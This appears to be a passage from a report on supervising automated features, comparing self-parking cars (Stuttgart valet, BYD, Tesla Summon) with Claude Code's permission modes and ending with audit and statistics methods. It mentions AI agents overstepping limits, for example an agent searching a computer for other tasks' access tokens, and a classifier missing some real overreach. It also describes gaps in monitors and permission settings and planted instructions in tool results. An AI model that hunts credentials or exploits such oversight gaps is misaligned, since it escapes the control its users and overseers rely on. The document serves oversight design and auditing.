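- In normal use, the feature may start and stop only in a parking space or another designated area.
- If the manufacturer does not allow occupants, the feature must not operate with a person or animal inside.
- The car must avoid collisions with people and obstacles in its path.
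- If the car has other automated driving features, they must interact safely with the parking feature.

At 30 km/h, the car moves faster than most people can run, so a person on foot could not keep up to supervise it, and the system has to be safe without that supervision.

Approval authorities must also have the feature tested for how it handles faults and obstacles. Testers cover a sensor while the car is moving, cut the car's wireless link to the garage and cause a fault in the garage's equipment. They place objects behind bends, on ramps and close to a stationary car, which must not start moving until the object is gone. Summon's crashes in snow and in tight spaces suggest these tests are useful. However, the object in the close-range test represents the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the feature can detect, so passing that test would not prove that a car can detect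 a short bollard.

The authority sets the pass mark for each test, so approval could be harder to get in one country than in another. Manufacturers choose the relevant scenarios from the EU's list, although the authority can ask for more.

The manufacturer alone is responsible for meeting these requirements, even if other companies help run the service. This matters in a garage like P6, where the carmaker, the sensor supplier and the garage operator could each blame the others for a failure. The operating manual must assign every safety role and include a process for assessing planned changes to the operating conditions. A rebuilt ramp, for example, should be reassessed before cars use it unsupervised.

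### BYD's promise to pay

In July 2025 BYD announced that it would cover losses in China when cars with its God's Eye system parked themselves. According to a translation of the announcement quoted in *BYD Will Cover The Repair Bill* (Stumpf, 2025), owners can take a claim to BYD's after-sales service instead of their insurer, so their premiums don't rise. The pledge covers repairs, damage to other people's property and compensation for injuries if a malfunction or an error in the algorithm caused the loss, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *China’s BYD takes on liability for its new Level-4 autonomous parking system* (2025).

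BYD described its parking as "comparable to" Level 4, which is a weaker claim than an approval like the one in Stuttgart, where an authority assessed the system in a particular garage. The translated announcement does not specify which car parks are suitable or whether the car has to be empty. It limits the cover to losses for which the vehicle is legally responsible, so a driver who hits a BYD while it is parking can't expect BYD to pay.

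The 2025 pledge did not cover road driving, which remained supervised. In May 2026, BYD extended the pledge to its navigation-assisted driving in Chinese cities for one year (BYD, 2026). It covers new buyers and existing owners who upgrade to version 5.0 of the software. EVMagz reported that BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, described this as accepting "Level 3 and Level 4 liability early during the Level 2 stage". Drivers still have to supervise the car in the city, even though BYD pays for some crashes.

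Most of BYD's competitors have not followed it in accepting liability. CarExpert's *BYD to accept liability for accidents caused by its self driving system* notes that Tesla, BMW and Hyundai require drivers to remain responsible when using semi-autonomous systems.

### What paying for crashes does for safety

A company that pays for crashes has a reason to prevent them. BYD should also learn about more crashes, because owners bring their claims to its own staff. A scraped bumper that an owner would otherwise have paid to fix without reporting it could help BYD find a fault.

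The size of the claims limits BYD's incentive to make the feature safer. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one parking manoeuvre in 10,000 leads to a claim, at an average of $1,000. Someone who parks 500 times a year would cost BYD $50 a year. An extra $200 sensor that prevented half of the claims would save $25 a year and take eight years to pay for itself. A pedestrian in the car park would want the sensor much sooner. The example shows that a company can afford a generous pledge without making its feature as safe as it could.

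Payment also comes after the harm, and although it can cover the repair of a dented door, it can't restore a person's health. The promise of payment could even cause crashes if it makes users feel safe enough to stop watching a feature that still needs their supervision.

BYD's pledge seems to have changed how people park. China Daily's *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents* (2026) reports that, by BYD's figures, use of the parking function rose from 21% to 93% after the pledge, while accident rates stayed "close to zero". BYD did not give the number of accidents or explain exactly what the percentages measure. If they reflect how often people used the function, the accident rate would have had to fall by 77% to keep the number of accidents the same.

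The conditions matter more for city driving, where BYD requires users to follow the system's rules, including supervising the car. A driver who looks away and crashes might therefore lose the cover. An assessor should ask BYD how it handles such claims, because a pledge that excludes inattentive drivers gives the company little reason to design for inattention.

### A gap in China's new standards

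Two mandatory standards for automated and assisted driving take effect in China in 2027, but neither seems to cover parking. The standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027 and excludes automated parking, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*. The standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* lists its three categories as basic single-lane driving, basic multi-lane driving and navigation-assisted driving.

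Calling a parking feature Level 4 therefore does not bring it under the Level 4 standard. BYD's city driving feature will have to meet detailed requirements on driver interaction, data recording and testing, but the new standards appear to include no equivalent requirements for the parking feature that BYD compares to Level 4. Other Chinese rules on vehicles and product safety may still apply to it.

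### Tesla's planned driverless parking

Tesla plans a feature, which its chief executive Elon Musk has called "Banish", that would let a car drop people off at an entrance and then find a parking space with nobody inside. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Will Soon Let Your Car Park Itself* (2025) reported that Musk said in October 2025 that it would arrive "in the near future". Teslarati's *Elon Musk teases Banish feature* explained that the parking part of Full Self-Driving was not yet good enough for public release.

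In June 2026, Tesletter's *Issue 415* reported that Banish was about three months away. Musk said that month that parking at the destination was "by far the biggest reason" people intervened in Full Self-Driving. He described interventions for critical safety reasons as extremely rare. According to Electrek (2026), the system tended to take the first open space it detected, even if the space was too close to other cars or far from the entrance.

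A poor choice of space is only an annoyance while a driver is in the car, but if the car is empty, nobody is there to move it out of a reserved bay or away from an exit it is blocking. Tesla would have to solve these problems as well as prevent collisions.

Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving to some owners in late November 2026. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a display that shows where the car is going to park. Tesla claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers, but Nedelea points out that the company does not give the baseline. Even a large improvement with a driver in the car would not show how well the car performs without one.

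凤凰网's *指哪停哪！特斯拉FSD v15要升级* (2026), a Chinese report from 2 December, adds that the car uses the owner's past parking habits to choose a space and can sometimes drive into the owner's garage. Musk expected an update within a week or two to let users tap a destination on the screen. The report describes Full Self-Driving as still needing continual supervision and does not mention a release of Banish, so Tesla appears not to have launched its driverless parking by early December, more than a year after Musk said it was near.

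Tesla could not create this feature just by extending Summon's limits. An owner inside a shop may be beyond Summon's 85-metre range, and a session ends after 7.5 minutes, while the video that prompted Musk's October 2025 promise showed a Tesla driving around a crowded Costco car park for 20 minutes. Even if Tesla raised both limits, the owner could not supervise the car from inside the shop because they can't see it. Tesla would have to provide its own remote supervisors or show that the car needs none within stated operating conditions.

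### Comparing the three approaches

| | Tesla Actually Smart Summon | Valet parking at Stuttgart Airport | BYD automated parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches | The phone user | Garage sensors, with no driver | The car, if it performs at Level 4 as BYD suggests |
| Who pays for damage | Tesla makes the driver responsible for safe use | The 2022 announcements do not say | BYD, for losses that are legally the vehicle's responsibility |
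| Where it works | Private car parks and driveways, near the user's phone | One garage, with eligible Mercedes models | China, with no list of approved places in the pledge |
| Evidence of safety | A federal investigation: 97 crashes, no injuries | Approval before launch, but no incident figures in the announcements | BYD's statement that accident rates are close to zero |

Summon looks worst by number of known crashes alone, but it also has the most public evidence. The Stuttgart announcements don't include a trip count, so the system's short record with no crashes might mean only that few people have used it. BYD presumably has far more data, but outsiders can't check a rate described only as close to zero.

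Stuttgart has the best arrangement on paper for moving an empty car, because its safety does not depend on a person who may be distracted or unable to see. It is also the hardest to expand. Live supervision can work over a wider area if the user has a good view and enough time to stop the car, but Summon users do not always have either. BYD's promise to pay could be added to either approach, and would be most useful if the company also published its claims and the number of parking manoeuvres.

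Tesla could adopt some of the Stuttgart system's precautions without equipping every car park with sensors. Since so many of Summon's incidents happened early in a session, the car could stay still while an obstacle is too close, or Tesla could require the user to stand beside it until it has left the space. Standing beside the car would be less convenient, especially in the rain, but it would let users see obstacles such as bollards.

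## How one feature can weaken the oversight of another

Two features that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a company lets one unsupervised task read customer records because it can't send anything, and lets another publish a weekly report because it has no access to confidential data. If the two tasks use the same folder, the second may publish customer data that the first saved there.

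Features can affect each other even if they share no software. For example, a driver whose car parks itself may come to watch it less closely on the road.

The earlier inventory of Claude Code lists seven features, which make 21 pairs to check, and either feature in a pair could weaken the oversight of the other. An assessor can save time by first noting which features share a login, a settings file, a data store or a reviewer, and skipping pairs that share none of these.

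### Shared credentials

A feature can bypass its own limits if it can use another feature's login. Anthropic describes an incident in which an agent's login failed partway through a task and the agent began searching the computer for other access tokens. Auto mode blocks such searches because those tokens may belong to a different task with different permissions.

A company can prevent one feature from weakening the oversight of another by giving each feature its own login, with only the powers it needs, and storing that login where other features can't read it. The second step is easy to forget. If a nightly report has a read-only login but the release tool's password is in a file on the same computer, the report task could use that password to change production data. Separate logins also let reviewers see in the logs which feature acted, but somebody has to renew and revoke more of them.

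### Settings that govern approval

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that determines which of its actions need approval. Claude Code therefore reviews changes to most of its own configuration. By default, it also blocks the agent from typing into Claude Code's interface, which Anthropic treats as the agent changing its own permissions or oversight. Another default rule blocks the agent from starting a second agent that runs with neither human approval nor a sandbox.

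The classifier ignores rules stored in a project's folder, and for the same reason, a project's settings file cannot make Claude Code start in auto mode or in bypassPermissions, the mode that skips nearly all checks.

Saved allow rules can weaken oversight too. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program may be convenient in Manual mode, but in auto mode it would let commands skip the classifier. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that allow any shell command, any program in a language such as Python, or any package script, along with rules that let subagents start without review. The settings file stays unchanged, and the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

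Switching from auto mode to Manual to be more careful can therefore reduce oversight. If the user has a broad Python rule, Python commands that the classifier was reviewing now run with no review. Many users have such rules, as the June 2026 figures showed. A user should delete the broad rules before relying on Manual mode for sensitive work.

The list of rules that auto mode sets aside also needs updating as the product gains tools. Anthropic had to add broad rules for Monitor, a tool that runs commands through the shell. In earlier versions, such a rule stayed active in auto mode, so Monitor's commands ran without classifier review. Anthropic acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete.

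### Outputs that another feature trusts

A feature with few powers can still cause harm if a more powerful one acts on what it writes. For example, some software teams use tools that release a new version when someone posts a particular comment, so an agent that can only post comments could trigger a release. Claude Code's classifier blocks comments that work as commands to other tools unless the user has authorised them.

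The safest defence is for the receiving feature to treat the text as information and require approval from an authorised person before it acts. Anthropic scans the results of an agent's tools for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads anything suspicious. This is weaker than requiring approval, because the agent may ignore the warning.

If an agent works overnight and also writes the summary that its human supervisor reads in the morning, the supervisor may approve the summary without learning what the agent did. The supervisor needs a record that the agent can't alter. By default, Claude Code's classifier lets the agent read its session transcripts but blocks it from writing to them.

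### Harmless steps that add up

An approval system that judges each step separately can allow every step of a harmful plan. Claude Code's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier is meant to judge what the program does, not just the command that starts it.

This is harder when the steps happen in different features. A classifier that reviews one session may have no information about what a scheduled task did the night before. In the customer records example, the reading and the publishing would both look normal.

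Access limits are more reliable here because they don't require anyone to recognise the plan. The company could keep the two tasks' folders separate, or have a person approve any file that moves from one to the other. Limits on spending or deletion should also apply to all features combined, because five features that may each spend $100 a day can together spend $500.

### Delegated work

When Claude Code's main agent hands work to a subagent, the main agent's instructions appear where a user's message normally would. A classifier that saw only the subagent's session would therefore mistake those instructions for the user's consent. Suppose a user asks for a tidier project, and the main agent tells a subagent to delete three shared branches. To that classifier, the user would appear to have requested the deletion.

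Auto mode's classifier checks a subagent's task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with what the user said and block it. Anthropic added a review after the subagent finishes because a subagent with a harmless task might read planted instructions while working.

That review only adds a warning to the report, because rejecting the report would not undo actions already taken and might discard useful work. The main agent could still rely on a bad report despite the warning, so it matters that auto mode also checks the main agent's later actions.

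Other products that delegate work need an equivalent rule. A subagent should receive the user's original request along with its instructions, and a request from another agent should never count as human approval.

### The FDA's policy on products with several functions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a policy for products when it reviews only some of their functions. Its *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product. Software that stores, transfers and analyses data therefore has three functions, and the FDA might review only the analysis.

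The FDA does not review the other functions just because they are in the same product. The manufacturer has to determine whether each one affects the safety or effectiveness of the function under review. If one does, the manufacturer assesses whether the effect could increase risk or reduce performance. The manufacturer must keep a record of the assessment even when it finds no effect, and FDA inspectors can ask to see that record.

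One of the FDA's examples is a phone app that looks for skin cancer in photographs. The FDA reviews the app but not the phone or its camera. Since a poor camera could lead to a wrong diagnosis, the manufacturer has to show through testing that the app works with the camera's images.

The FDA recommends separating the reviewed function from the product's other functions as far as possible, for example by keeping their code and data apart. This makes the reviewed function easier to assess and less likely to depend on something unreviewed. If the manufacturer can't separate them, it should explain the connections and control the risks. For cybersecurity, the FDA tells manufacturers to assume that someone may harm the reviewed function through another one, deliberately or by accident.

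Features can also be kept separate by running at different times. In another example, a cosmetic treatment device has an app that uploads treatment data but can't transfer anything while the device is delivering energy. The FDA concludes that the app does not affect the treatment. A company could similarly prevent a scheduled agent from changing a database while a person is migrating it.

The guidance is not legally binding, and it is meant to protect the safety and effectiveness of medical functions, not human oversight in general. Its method suits AI products because it limits the assessor's task to examining the supervised feature closely and looking at other features only where they could affect it.

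### A test for a pair of features

The first five questions below adapt the FDA's questions to AI products. For example, the FDA asks whether two functions compete for processor time, but in an AI product they may compete for a reviewer's time instead. The last question covers combined harm, which the FDA's list does not directly address.

The table applies them to two of Claude Code's modes. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a plan. It normally can't edit files until the user approves the plan. In bypassPermissions mode, it can edit files and run commands with almost no checks.

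| Question | Effect of bypassPermissions on plan mode |
|---|---|
| Can the unsupervised feature change the controls on the supervised one? | Yes. If bypassPermissions is available in an interactive terminal session, Claude Code stops enforcing plan mode's block on edits |
| Does the supervised feature, or its reviewer, rely on what the other produces? | Possibly. The agent may base its plan on files that it changed earlier without review |
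| Do they share a login? | Yes. Both use the user's account on the computer |
| Do they share a screen or a control? | Yes. The same keys switch between them |
| Do they compete for a person's attention? | Yes. One answer can approve the plan and also turn off most later prompts |
| Could they cause harm together that neither review considered? | Yes. The user may expect no edits before approval, while the agent can make them |

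In plan mode, Claude Code instructs the agent to plan without editing files. But if bypassPermissions is available, any edit the agent attempts goes through, even when the user isn't in bypassPermissions. The status bar is little help in spotting this, because Anthropic lists only one label for plan mode.

An assessor who tested plan mode in an ordinary session would correctly report that edits need prior approval. That finding would be wrong for a developer who starts every session with bypassPermissions available. The inventory therefore needs an entry for each case, unless the company removes one of them.

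Removing bypassPermissions is fairly easy. A user can't enter the mode from a session that started without it, and an administrator can block it for the whole organisation. Developers who need it could use it in an isolated environment, the kind of separation the FDA recommends. The company should then repeat the test, because moving bypassPermissions to another environment doesn't help if that environment has the same logins.

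### Drivers who had two kinds of automation

Even well-separated features can confuse users. Psychologists use the term *mode confusion* for cases where someone is wrong about which mode a system is in, or misunderstands what the current mode requires of them.

*Who's in charge?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) studied 20 drivers in a car that offered both Level 2 and Level 4 automation. Each drove for about 90 minutes in the San Francisco Bay Area at rush hour. Drivers could turn on Level 2 whenever they wanted, but the car offered Level 4 only in dense traffic. A hidden test driver in the back seat operated Level 4, which participants believed was automatic. Before setting off, participants received spoken and written explanations of both features and of their responsibility in each.

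The driver was responsible at Level 2 and the car at Level 4, but only two of the 20 drivers felt that way. Most felt responsible at both levels. Ten mentioned sitting in the driver's seat as a reason for feeling responsible at Level 4.

This does not mean that 90% of drivers would make a dangerous mistake. A driver who feels responsible at Level 4 gives up some of the feature's benefit but is unlikely to cause a crash as a result. People may also feel morally or legally responsible for a car they know is driving itself. The dangerous error is feeling too little responsibility at Level 2, and fewer drivers gave reasons for that. One pointed out that the car was steering, accelerating and braking, and another said it performed too well to need a driver's help.

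In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) observed and interviewed sixteen drivers who spent about 45 minutes on a public highway in Gothenburg, Sweden, in a car with manual, Level 2 and Level 3 driving modes. Some turned off Level 2 by accident, some were unsure which mode they were in after Level 3 ended, and some misjudged the current mode while driving.

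Both groups were small. The drivers were also new to the car, so they might make fewer mistakes with practice. But a driver's first weeks with a car matter for safety too, and most owners would get less preparation than these participants did.

Kim and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when they had only Level 2. This suggests that adding a more capable feature can make people worse at supervising the existing one, even if the existing one stays the same.

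### Misleading names

In October 2026, Tesla began calling its supervised driving system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, while keeping "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that the change was meant to help Tesla win approval in Europe. The Dutch regulator had approved a more restricted version of the system in April and stressed that a vehicle using it "is not self-driving". Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD Tesla Assisted Driving in China* (2026) had reported in May that Tesla was using the same name in China.

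The European name is better because it describes the driver's job more accurately. But the name now differs between countries, and a European owner who watches an American video about "Full Self-Driving" might expect their own car to do the same things.

In 2025, California's motor vehicle department threatened to suspend Tesla's sales over the company's marketing, but dropped the threat after Tesla agreed to changes that included phasing out the name "Autopilot". According to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*, a software update replaced "Autopilot" in the car's display with "Self-Driving". The new label could mislead drivers more than the old one.

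Names like these plausibly make people less attentive, but the dispute over Tesla's branding doesn't show how large the effect is. Tesla could measure it by comparing how well European drivers supervised the system before and after the name changed, provided the software stayed the same.

Software settings can have misleading names too. In Claude Code's settings files, the value "default" selects Manual mode, although most interactive sessions now start in auto mode when the setting is left blank. The clearer value "manual" also works, both in the settings file and in the command that starts a session.

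### Changed defaults

Changing a default can mislead people who know the product well. Someone used to Manual mode may assume that if no prompt appears, the agent isn't doing anything risky. In auto mode, the lack of a prompt may mean only that the classifier has allowed the action.

When Anthropic changed the default starting mode, it kept the existing setting for users who had already chosen a mode, and asked many of them once whether they wanted to switch. Users who had never chosen a mode got a notice instead. In the terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode. In Visual Studio Code, it stays on the new-conversation screen until the user dismisses it.

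It would be better to require a choice from people who have never chosen a mode, because they probably know the least about the modes and would benefit most from having to choose. If the product doesn't require this, a company can set the starting mode centrally and tell its staff what they now have to check. It should also review any procedure that relies on the old prompts, such as an instruction to "read each command before approving it".

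### Remedies and their evidence

The most obvious remedy is to show the current mode, but a symbol on a screen is easy to miss. In the study by Novakazi and colleagues, the car displayed an icon when drivers needed to put their hands on the wheel, and many noticed it only after a chime sounded. *Adaptive automation* describes an experiment in which the car took over from distracted drivers. A bar on the dashboard showed whether automation was on, but it was hard for drivers to check while they were looking at something else.

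Displays that use more than one sense seem to help. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) used a driving simulator to compare a basic visual display with one that conveyed the automation's limits through several senses. The multisensory display made drivers more aware of which mode the automation was in, though the benefit depended on the situation. It also increased their trust in the automation, which is desirable only if the automation is reliable enough to justify it.

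Claude Code shows its mode in a status bar, which a developer working in another window won't see. Showing the mode where the user has to make a decision would be more useful. For example, the message that a task is finished could include a note that nobody reviewed the file edits.

Deliberate activation means making it hard to start an unsupervised feature by accident. In the Gothenburg study, drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel to start Level 3, but only had to press one for Level 2. Kim and colleagues observed accidental deactivations of Level 2, which fits the idea that easy controls lead to slips. They did not test Level 3 with an easier control, so their results don't show how much the two buttons helped.

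Claude Code has strong protection against entering bypassPermissions by accident. The user must make it available when the session starts and accept a warning the first time. After that, Shift+Tab includes it when cycling through modes, and a user may pass through it on the way to auto mode. Shift+Tab also leaves plan mode if no prompt is open but approves the plan if one is, so a user trying to return to an earlier mode could start the work by mistake. Using different keys for approving work and changing modes would prevent this.

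Some Claude Code prompts include an option that both approves a command and switches to auto mode. This saves time, but a user thinking about the command may pay little attention to the change of mode. Asking about the mode separately would make that decision more deliberate.

In a clear handover, the person knows that control has changed, what they now have to do and how long they have to do it. The Level 4 feature in California gave drivers a visual and a sound cue, and up to a minute to take over. The confusion Kim and colleagues saw after Level 3 ended suggests that a request to take over isn't enough. The car should also make clear whether it will still help with steering or speed.

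When auto mode in Claude Code pauses after repeated blocks, a single approval turns it back on, so a user who thinks they have taken charge of the session may have made only one decision. Claude Code handles the handover well when a user switches modes while the classifier is checking an action. If the new mode would not have used the classifier, Claude Code discards the verdict and normally asks the user.

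Reducing the number of modes has the most direct support, from Feldhütter's comparison. Claude Code has six permission modes, and few teams need them all. An administrator could turn off bypassPermissions and teach staff only Manual, plan and auto mode. Training can also help, though a company would have to repeat it whenever the modes changed. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones.

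### The case for one rule per product

If extra modes cause errors, a company might do better with a single rule for the whole product, such as "always watch the car" or "approve every action". People can remember a single rule, and they can't apply the wrong one. Most of the drivers in California already felt responsible in both modes, so a rule to always watch the car would match what they believed.

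If a single strict rule requires people to supervise every feature, they may tire from supervising features that don't need it and have less attention left for the ones that do.

The choice depends on how often people mistake the mode and how much their attention drops under the single rule. As a hypothetical example, suppose a person catches 60% of errors when supervising only the features that need it, 50% when supervising everything, and none when they mistake the mode.

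| How often the person wrongly thinks no supervision is needed | Caught with separate rules | Caught with one strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 54% | 50% |
| 20% | 48% | 50% |

Separate rules are better here as long as the person mistakes the mode less than about 17% of the time. If attention dropped only from 60% to 57% under the single rule, that threshold would be 5%. A company that doesn't know how often its users mistake the mode therefore can't assume that separate rules are safer.

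A single rule makes the most sense when people switch modes often, supervision takes little effort and a mistake could injure someone. For example, if a car would switch between Level 2 and Level 3 every few minutes on some roads, its maker could leave out Level 3 there. The rule makes less sense for a nightly task and a coding agent that a developer uses during the day, because the developer is unlikely to confuse the two.

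Companies can also set detailed requirements for each feature while giving users simple rules. A developer might need to remember only that the agent may work alone in a test environment and that a person approves every change to production. The software would enforce the finer limits on files, logins and spending. This works only if the boundary between test and production is obvious to the user and the agent can't cross it without approval.

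## Auditing oversight feature by feature

A company that requires a person to approve every change to production still has to find out whether anyone does. An audit can check this in five steps:

1. Compare the inventory with the product as people actually run it.
2. Test whether the software enforces each oversight requirement.
3. Examine a sample of the records.
4. Calculate an incident rate for each feature.
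5. Repeat the work after any change of model, powers or default settings.

The order saves effort. There is little point in studying how carefully people answer a prompt if the agent can act without it.

### Comparing the inventory with the running product

A company's central policy may not match what is on each developer's machine. Claude Code can send records of its activity to the company's own monitoring system, and Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes several records that help to check an inventory. They list each session's plug-ins and hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points) and the source of its centrally managed settings. If an administrator turns on an extra option, each session also sends a digest, a code computed from those settings. Machines with the same digest have the same central policy.

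Suppose 188 of a company's 200 machines send the expected digest, 7 send a different one and 5 send nothing. The seven have the wrong policy, which an administrator can correct. The other five might be idle, running a version too old to send the digest, or no longer reporting to the company, so someone has to check them. The 188 may still differ in their personal allow rules, which the digest does not cover.

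A log can be empty even if people used the feature. A settings file on developers' computers does not turn on logging for Claude Code's cloud sessions, and developer or project settings can stop some records unless an administrator has locked the relevant settings centrally. Cowork, another agent in the Claude desktop app, has separate logging settings. Anthropic's *Monitoring* warns that if a company restricts Cowork's network access without allowing the monitoring system's address, the records disappear without an error. The auditor should therefore perform a known action in each product and check that it appears in the log.

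### Testing enforcement

The auditor can test most requirements in a test account, with a dummy database or a mailbox that can't reach real customers.

| Requirement | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Request the action twice, refusing the prompt once and ignoring it once | The action runs either time |
| Live supervision | Stop the feature partway, then repeat the test with a poor connection | It continues, or stops too late to prevent harm |
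| Later review | Put a known mistake into the work | The reviewer doesn't find it while it is still reversible |
| Prohibition | Ask for the action in plain words | The action runs |
| Limit on each run | Supply more work than the limit allows | The feature exceeds the limit |

Auditors need to repeat these tests in each permission mode, because plan mode in Claude Code blocks edits in some sessions but not in others. With seven features and six modes, there are up to 42 combinations to test. A company that turned off three of the modes would have at most 21, which is another reason to offer fewer modes.

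### What each log entry needs

An auditor must be able to reconstruct each action and the decision behind it. For most features, nine items are enough to do this. The last column shows what Claude Code can record, according to Anthropic.

| Item | Why the auditor needs it | What Claude Code records |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | To calculate separate rates | The tool, the session and any subagent type, from which the auditor works out the feature |
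| Mode | The same action may need approval in only some modes | Each change of mode |
| Trigger | A person, a clock or another agent may have started the work | An identifier linking the action to a prompt |
| Who or what approved it | To separate human decisions from automatic ones | A person's choice, a hook, or "config" |
| What they saw | People can't judge a risk that the prompt leaves out | The command and its description, with detailed logging on |
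| Time taken | Very fast approvals suggest that nobody read the prompt | Waiting time, with optional tracing on |
| Action | To compare it with what the user asked for | The tool's name, plus the full command with detailed logging on |
| Result | An approved action may still fail | Success or failure |
| Whether anyone undid it | A reversal may point to a mistake nobody reported | No direct record, though the auditor can look for later reversals of a logged code change |

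The label "config" is too broad for an audit because it covers allow rules, central policy, the current permission mode and approvals the user gave earlier for the whole session, and the log does not show which one applied. Auto mode's classifier has no label of its own, so an auditor can't tell from this field whether the classifier reviewed a command or an allow rule let it through.

Labels that attribute an approval to a person can also mislead. In non-interactive sessions, when a later action matches a saved approval, Claude Code gives it the same label as the user's original choice. The log of an overnight run could therefore show hundreds of user approvals from hours when the user was asleep.

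GitHub records some of the same items for Copilot. GitHub's *Agentic audit log events* describes fields that mark an action as an agent's and identify the session and the person who started it, although that person may not have approved the particular action. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that Copilot's code changes link to the logs of the session that produced them. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a preview feature that lets companies send prompts, responses and tool calls to their own monitoring systems.

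Claude Code and Cowork export their records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about how software runs. Its conventions for generative AI include shared names for the model, the tool call, and similar items. Claude Code uses some of these names, but it uses its own for records of permission decisions and mode changes. The standard makes it easier to collect records from several agents in one place, but an auditor still has to check whether "accept" means the same thing in different vendors' records.

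Records also have to last until the audit. By default, Claude Code deletes session transcripts from the user's computer after 30 days, so a quarterly audit would find only the last month's. GitHub keeps audit events for 180 days, according to its *Review audit logs*. This is a few days short of the six months the AI Act will require for high-risk systems, so a company with that duty would need to export the events.

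### Choosing which records to examine

A random sample of all logged actions will mostly contain routine work. Out of 100,000 actions, 99,000 might be file edits, 990 emails and 10 database migrations. A random sample of 200 would have about a 2% chance of including a migration. An auditor could instead examine all 10 migrations, 100 emails and 90 edits, which is also 200 actions.

Sampling the log can't reveal actions that were never logged. To detect them, the auditor needs a count from another source. If the mail server sent 1,004 of the agent's emails and the log contains 990, someone has to explain the other 14.

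Whoever grades the sample should not have made the original decisions, and should not see them until grading is finished. Otherwise, the grader may assume that an approved action was safe.

### Approval times and rejection rates

Human oversight is nominal if it exists on paper but rarely affects what the agent does. The auditor can start by counting how many actions a person decided on. Of 1,000 logged commands, 900 might have the label "config", while a person approved 97 and refused 3. The inventory may list this as prior approval, but 90% of the commands ran without anyone deciding on them at the time. The person refused 3% of the 100 prompts, which is 0.3% of all commands.

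Claude Code can record how long each permission decision took, through a tracing feature that Anthropic leaves off by default. Short times are more informative than long ones, because nobody can read a 40-word request in one second, but someone who took ten minutes may have been reading or away from the screen. The share of approvals that were too fast to allow reading is a better measure than the average time, which one long delay can distort. If nine approvals take a second each and the tenth takes ten minutes, the average is about a minute.

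Fast approval isn't always careless, since a developer may recognise a command they have approved fifty times. The prompt then adds little, and a narrow allow rule might be better.

A low rejection rate is hard to interpret until the auditor knows how many requests should have been rejected. Suppose an expert grades 200 random requests and finds that 4 of them, or 2%, should have been rejected. At that rate, a reviewer who approved 600 similar requests in a row should have rejected about 12, and the chance that all 600 deserved approval is about 1 in 180,000. The 2% is only an estimate, but even at 0.8%, the low end of its 95% confidence interval, the chance would be less than 1%. The reviewer is almost certainly approving requests that they should reject.

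The auditor should count dismissed prompts separately. Claude Code records them as rejections, but a person who closes a prompt without answering may not have judged the action.

A company can test its reviewers with planted prompts, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. If reviewers refuse 10 of 50 planted prompts, their measured catch rate is 20%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. Staff should know that such tests happen, though not when, and should learn the result soon afterward so they don't keep investigating an attack that never took place.

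### How many clean uses are enough

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by *exposure*, which is how often people use the feature. Pooling several features can hide a high rate in one of them. If an agent makes a million file edits with 10 incidents and 1,000 database migrations with 5, the combined rate is about 1 in 67,000, but the rate for migrations is 1 in 200.

A feature with no incidents doesn't necessarily have a rate of zero. If each use has a chance p of causing an incident, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small values of p, this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n clean uses, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

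**3/n**

To show that a feature causes fewer than 1 incident in 100,000 uses, a company needs 300,000 clean uses. Each incident increases the number:

| Incidents seen | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Uses needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775,000 |

A feature that people use 1,000 times a day would take 300 days to reach 300,000 uses. A company that runs 200 tasks a night would need more than four years, and the model would probably change long before then. Most companies can't show by counting uses alone that a rarely used feature is this safe, so they have to rely on deliberate tests and on limits to the harm it can do.

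The calculation also assumes that someone notices every incident, but when nobody checks a feature's results, incidents can go unrecorded until someone complains. If reviewers notice only half of incidents, the company needs 600,000 uses without a known incident. If they notice 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, it needs about 2.2 million.

### What 52 cases can show

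Auto mode's classifier missed about nine of 52 cases of real overreach, or 17%. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 220 cases.

Collecting more cases would not remove a bias in how Anthropic found them. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier might also be worse at detecting such overreach.

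### Summon's missing exposure figure

NHTSA counted 159 incidents with Summon in "millions" of sessions but did not publish the exact number of sessions. The rate depends heavily on that number:

| Sessions | Rate of all 159 incidents | Rate of the 97 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 in 12,600 | 1 in 20,600 |
| 5 million | 1 in 31,400 | 1 in 51,500 |

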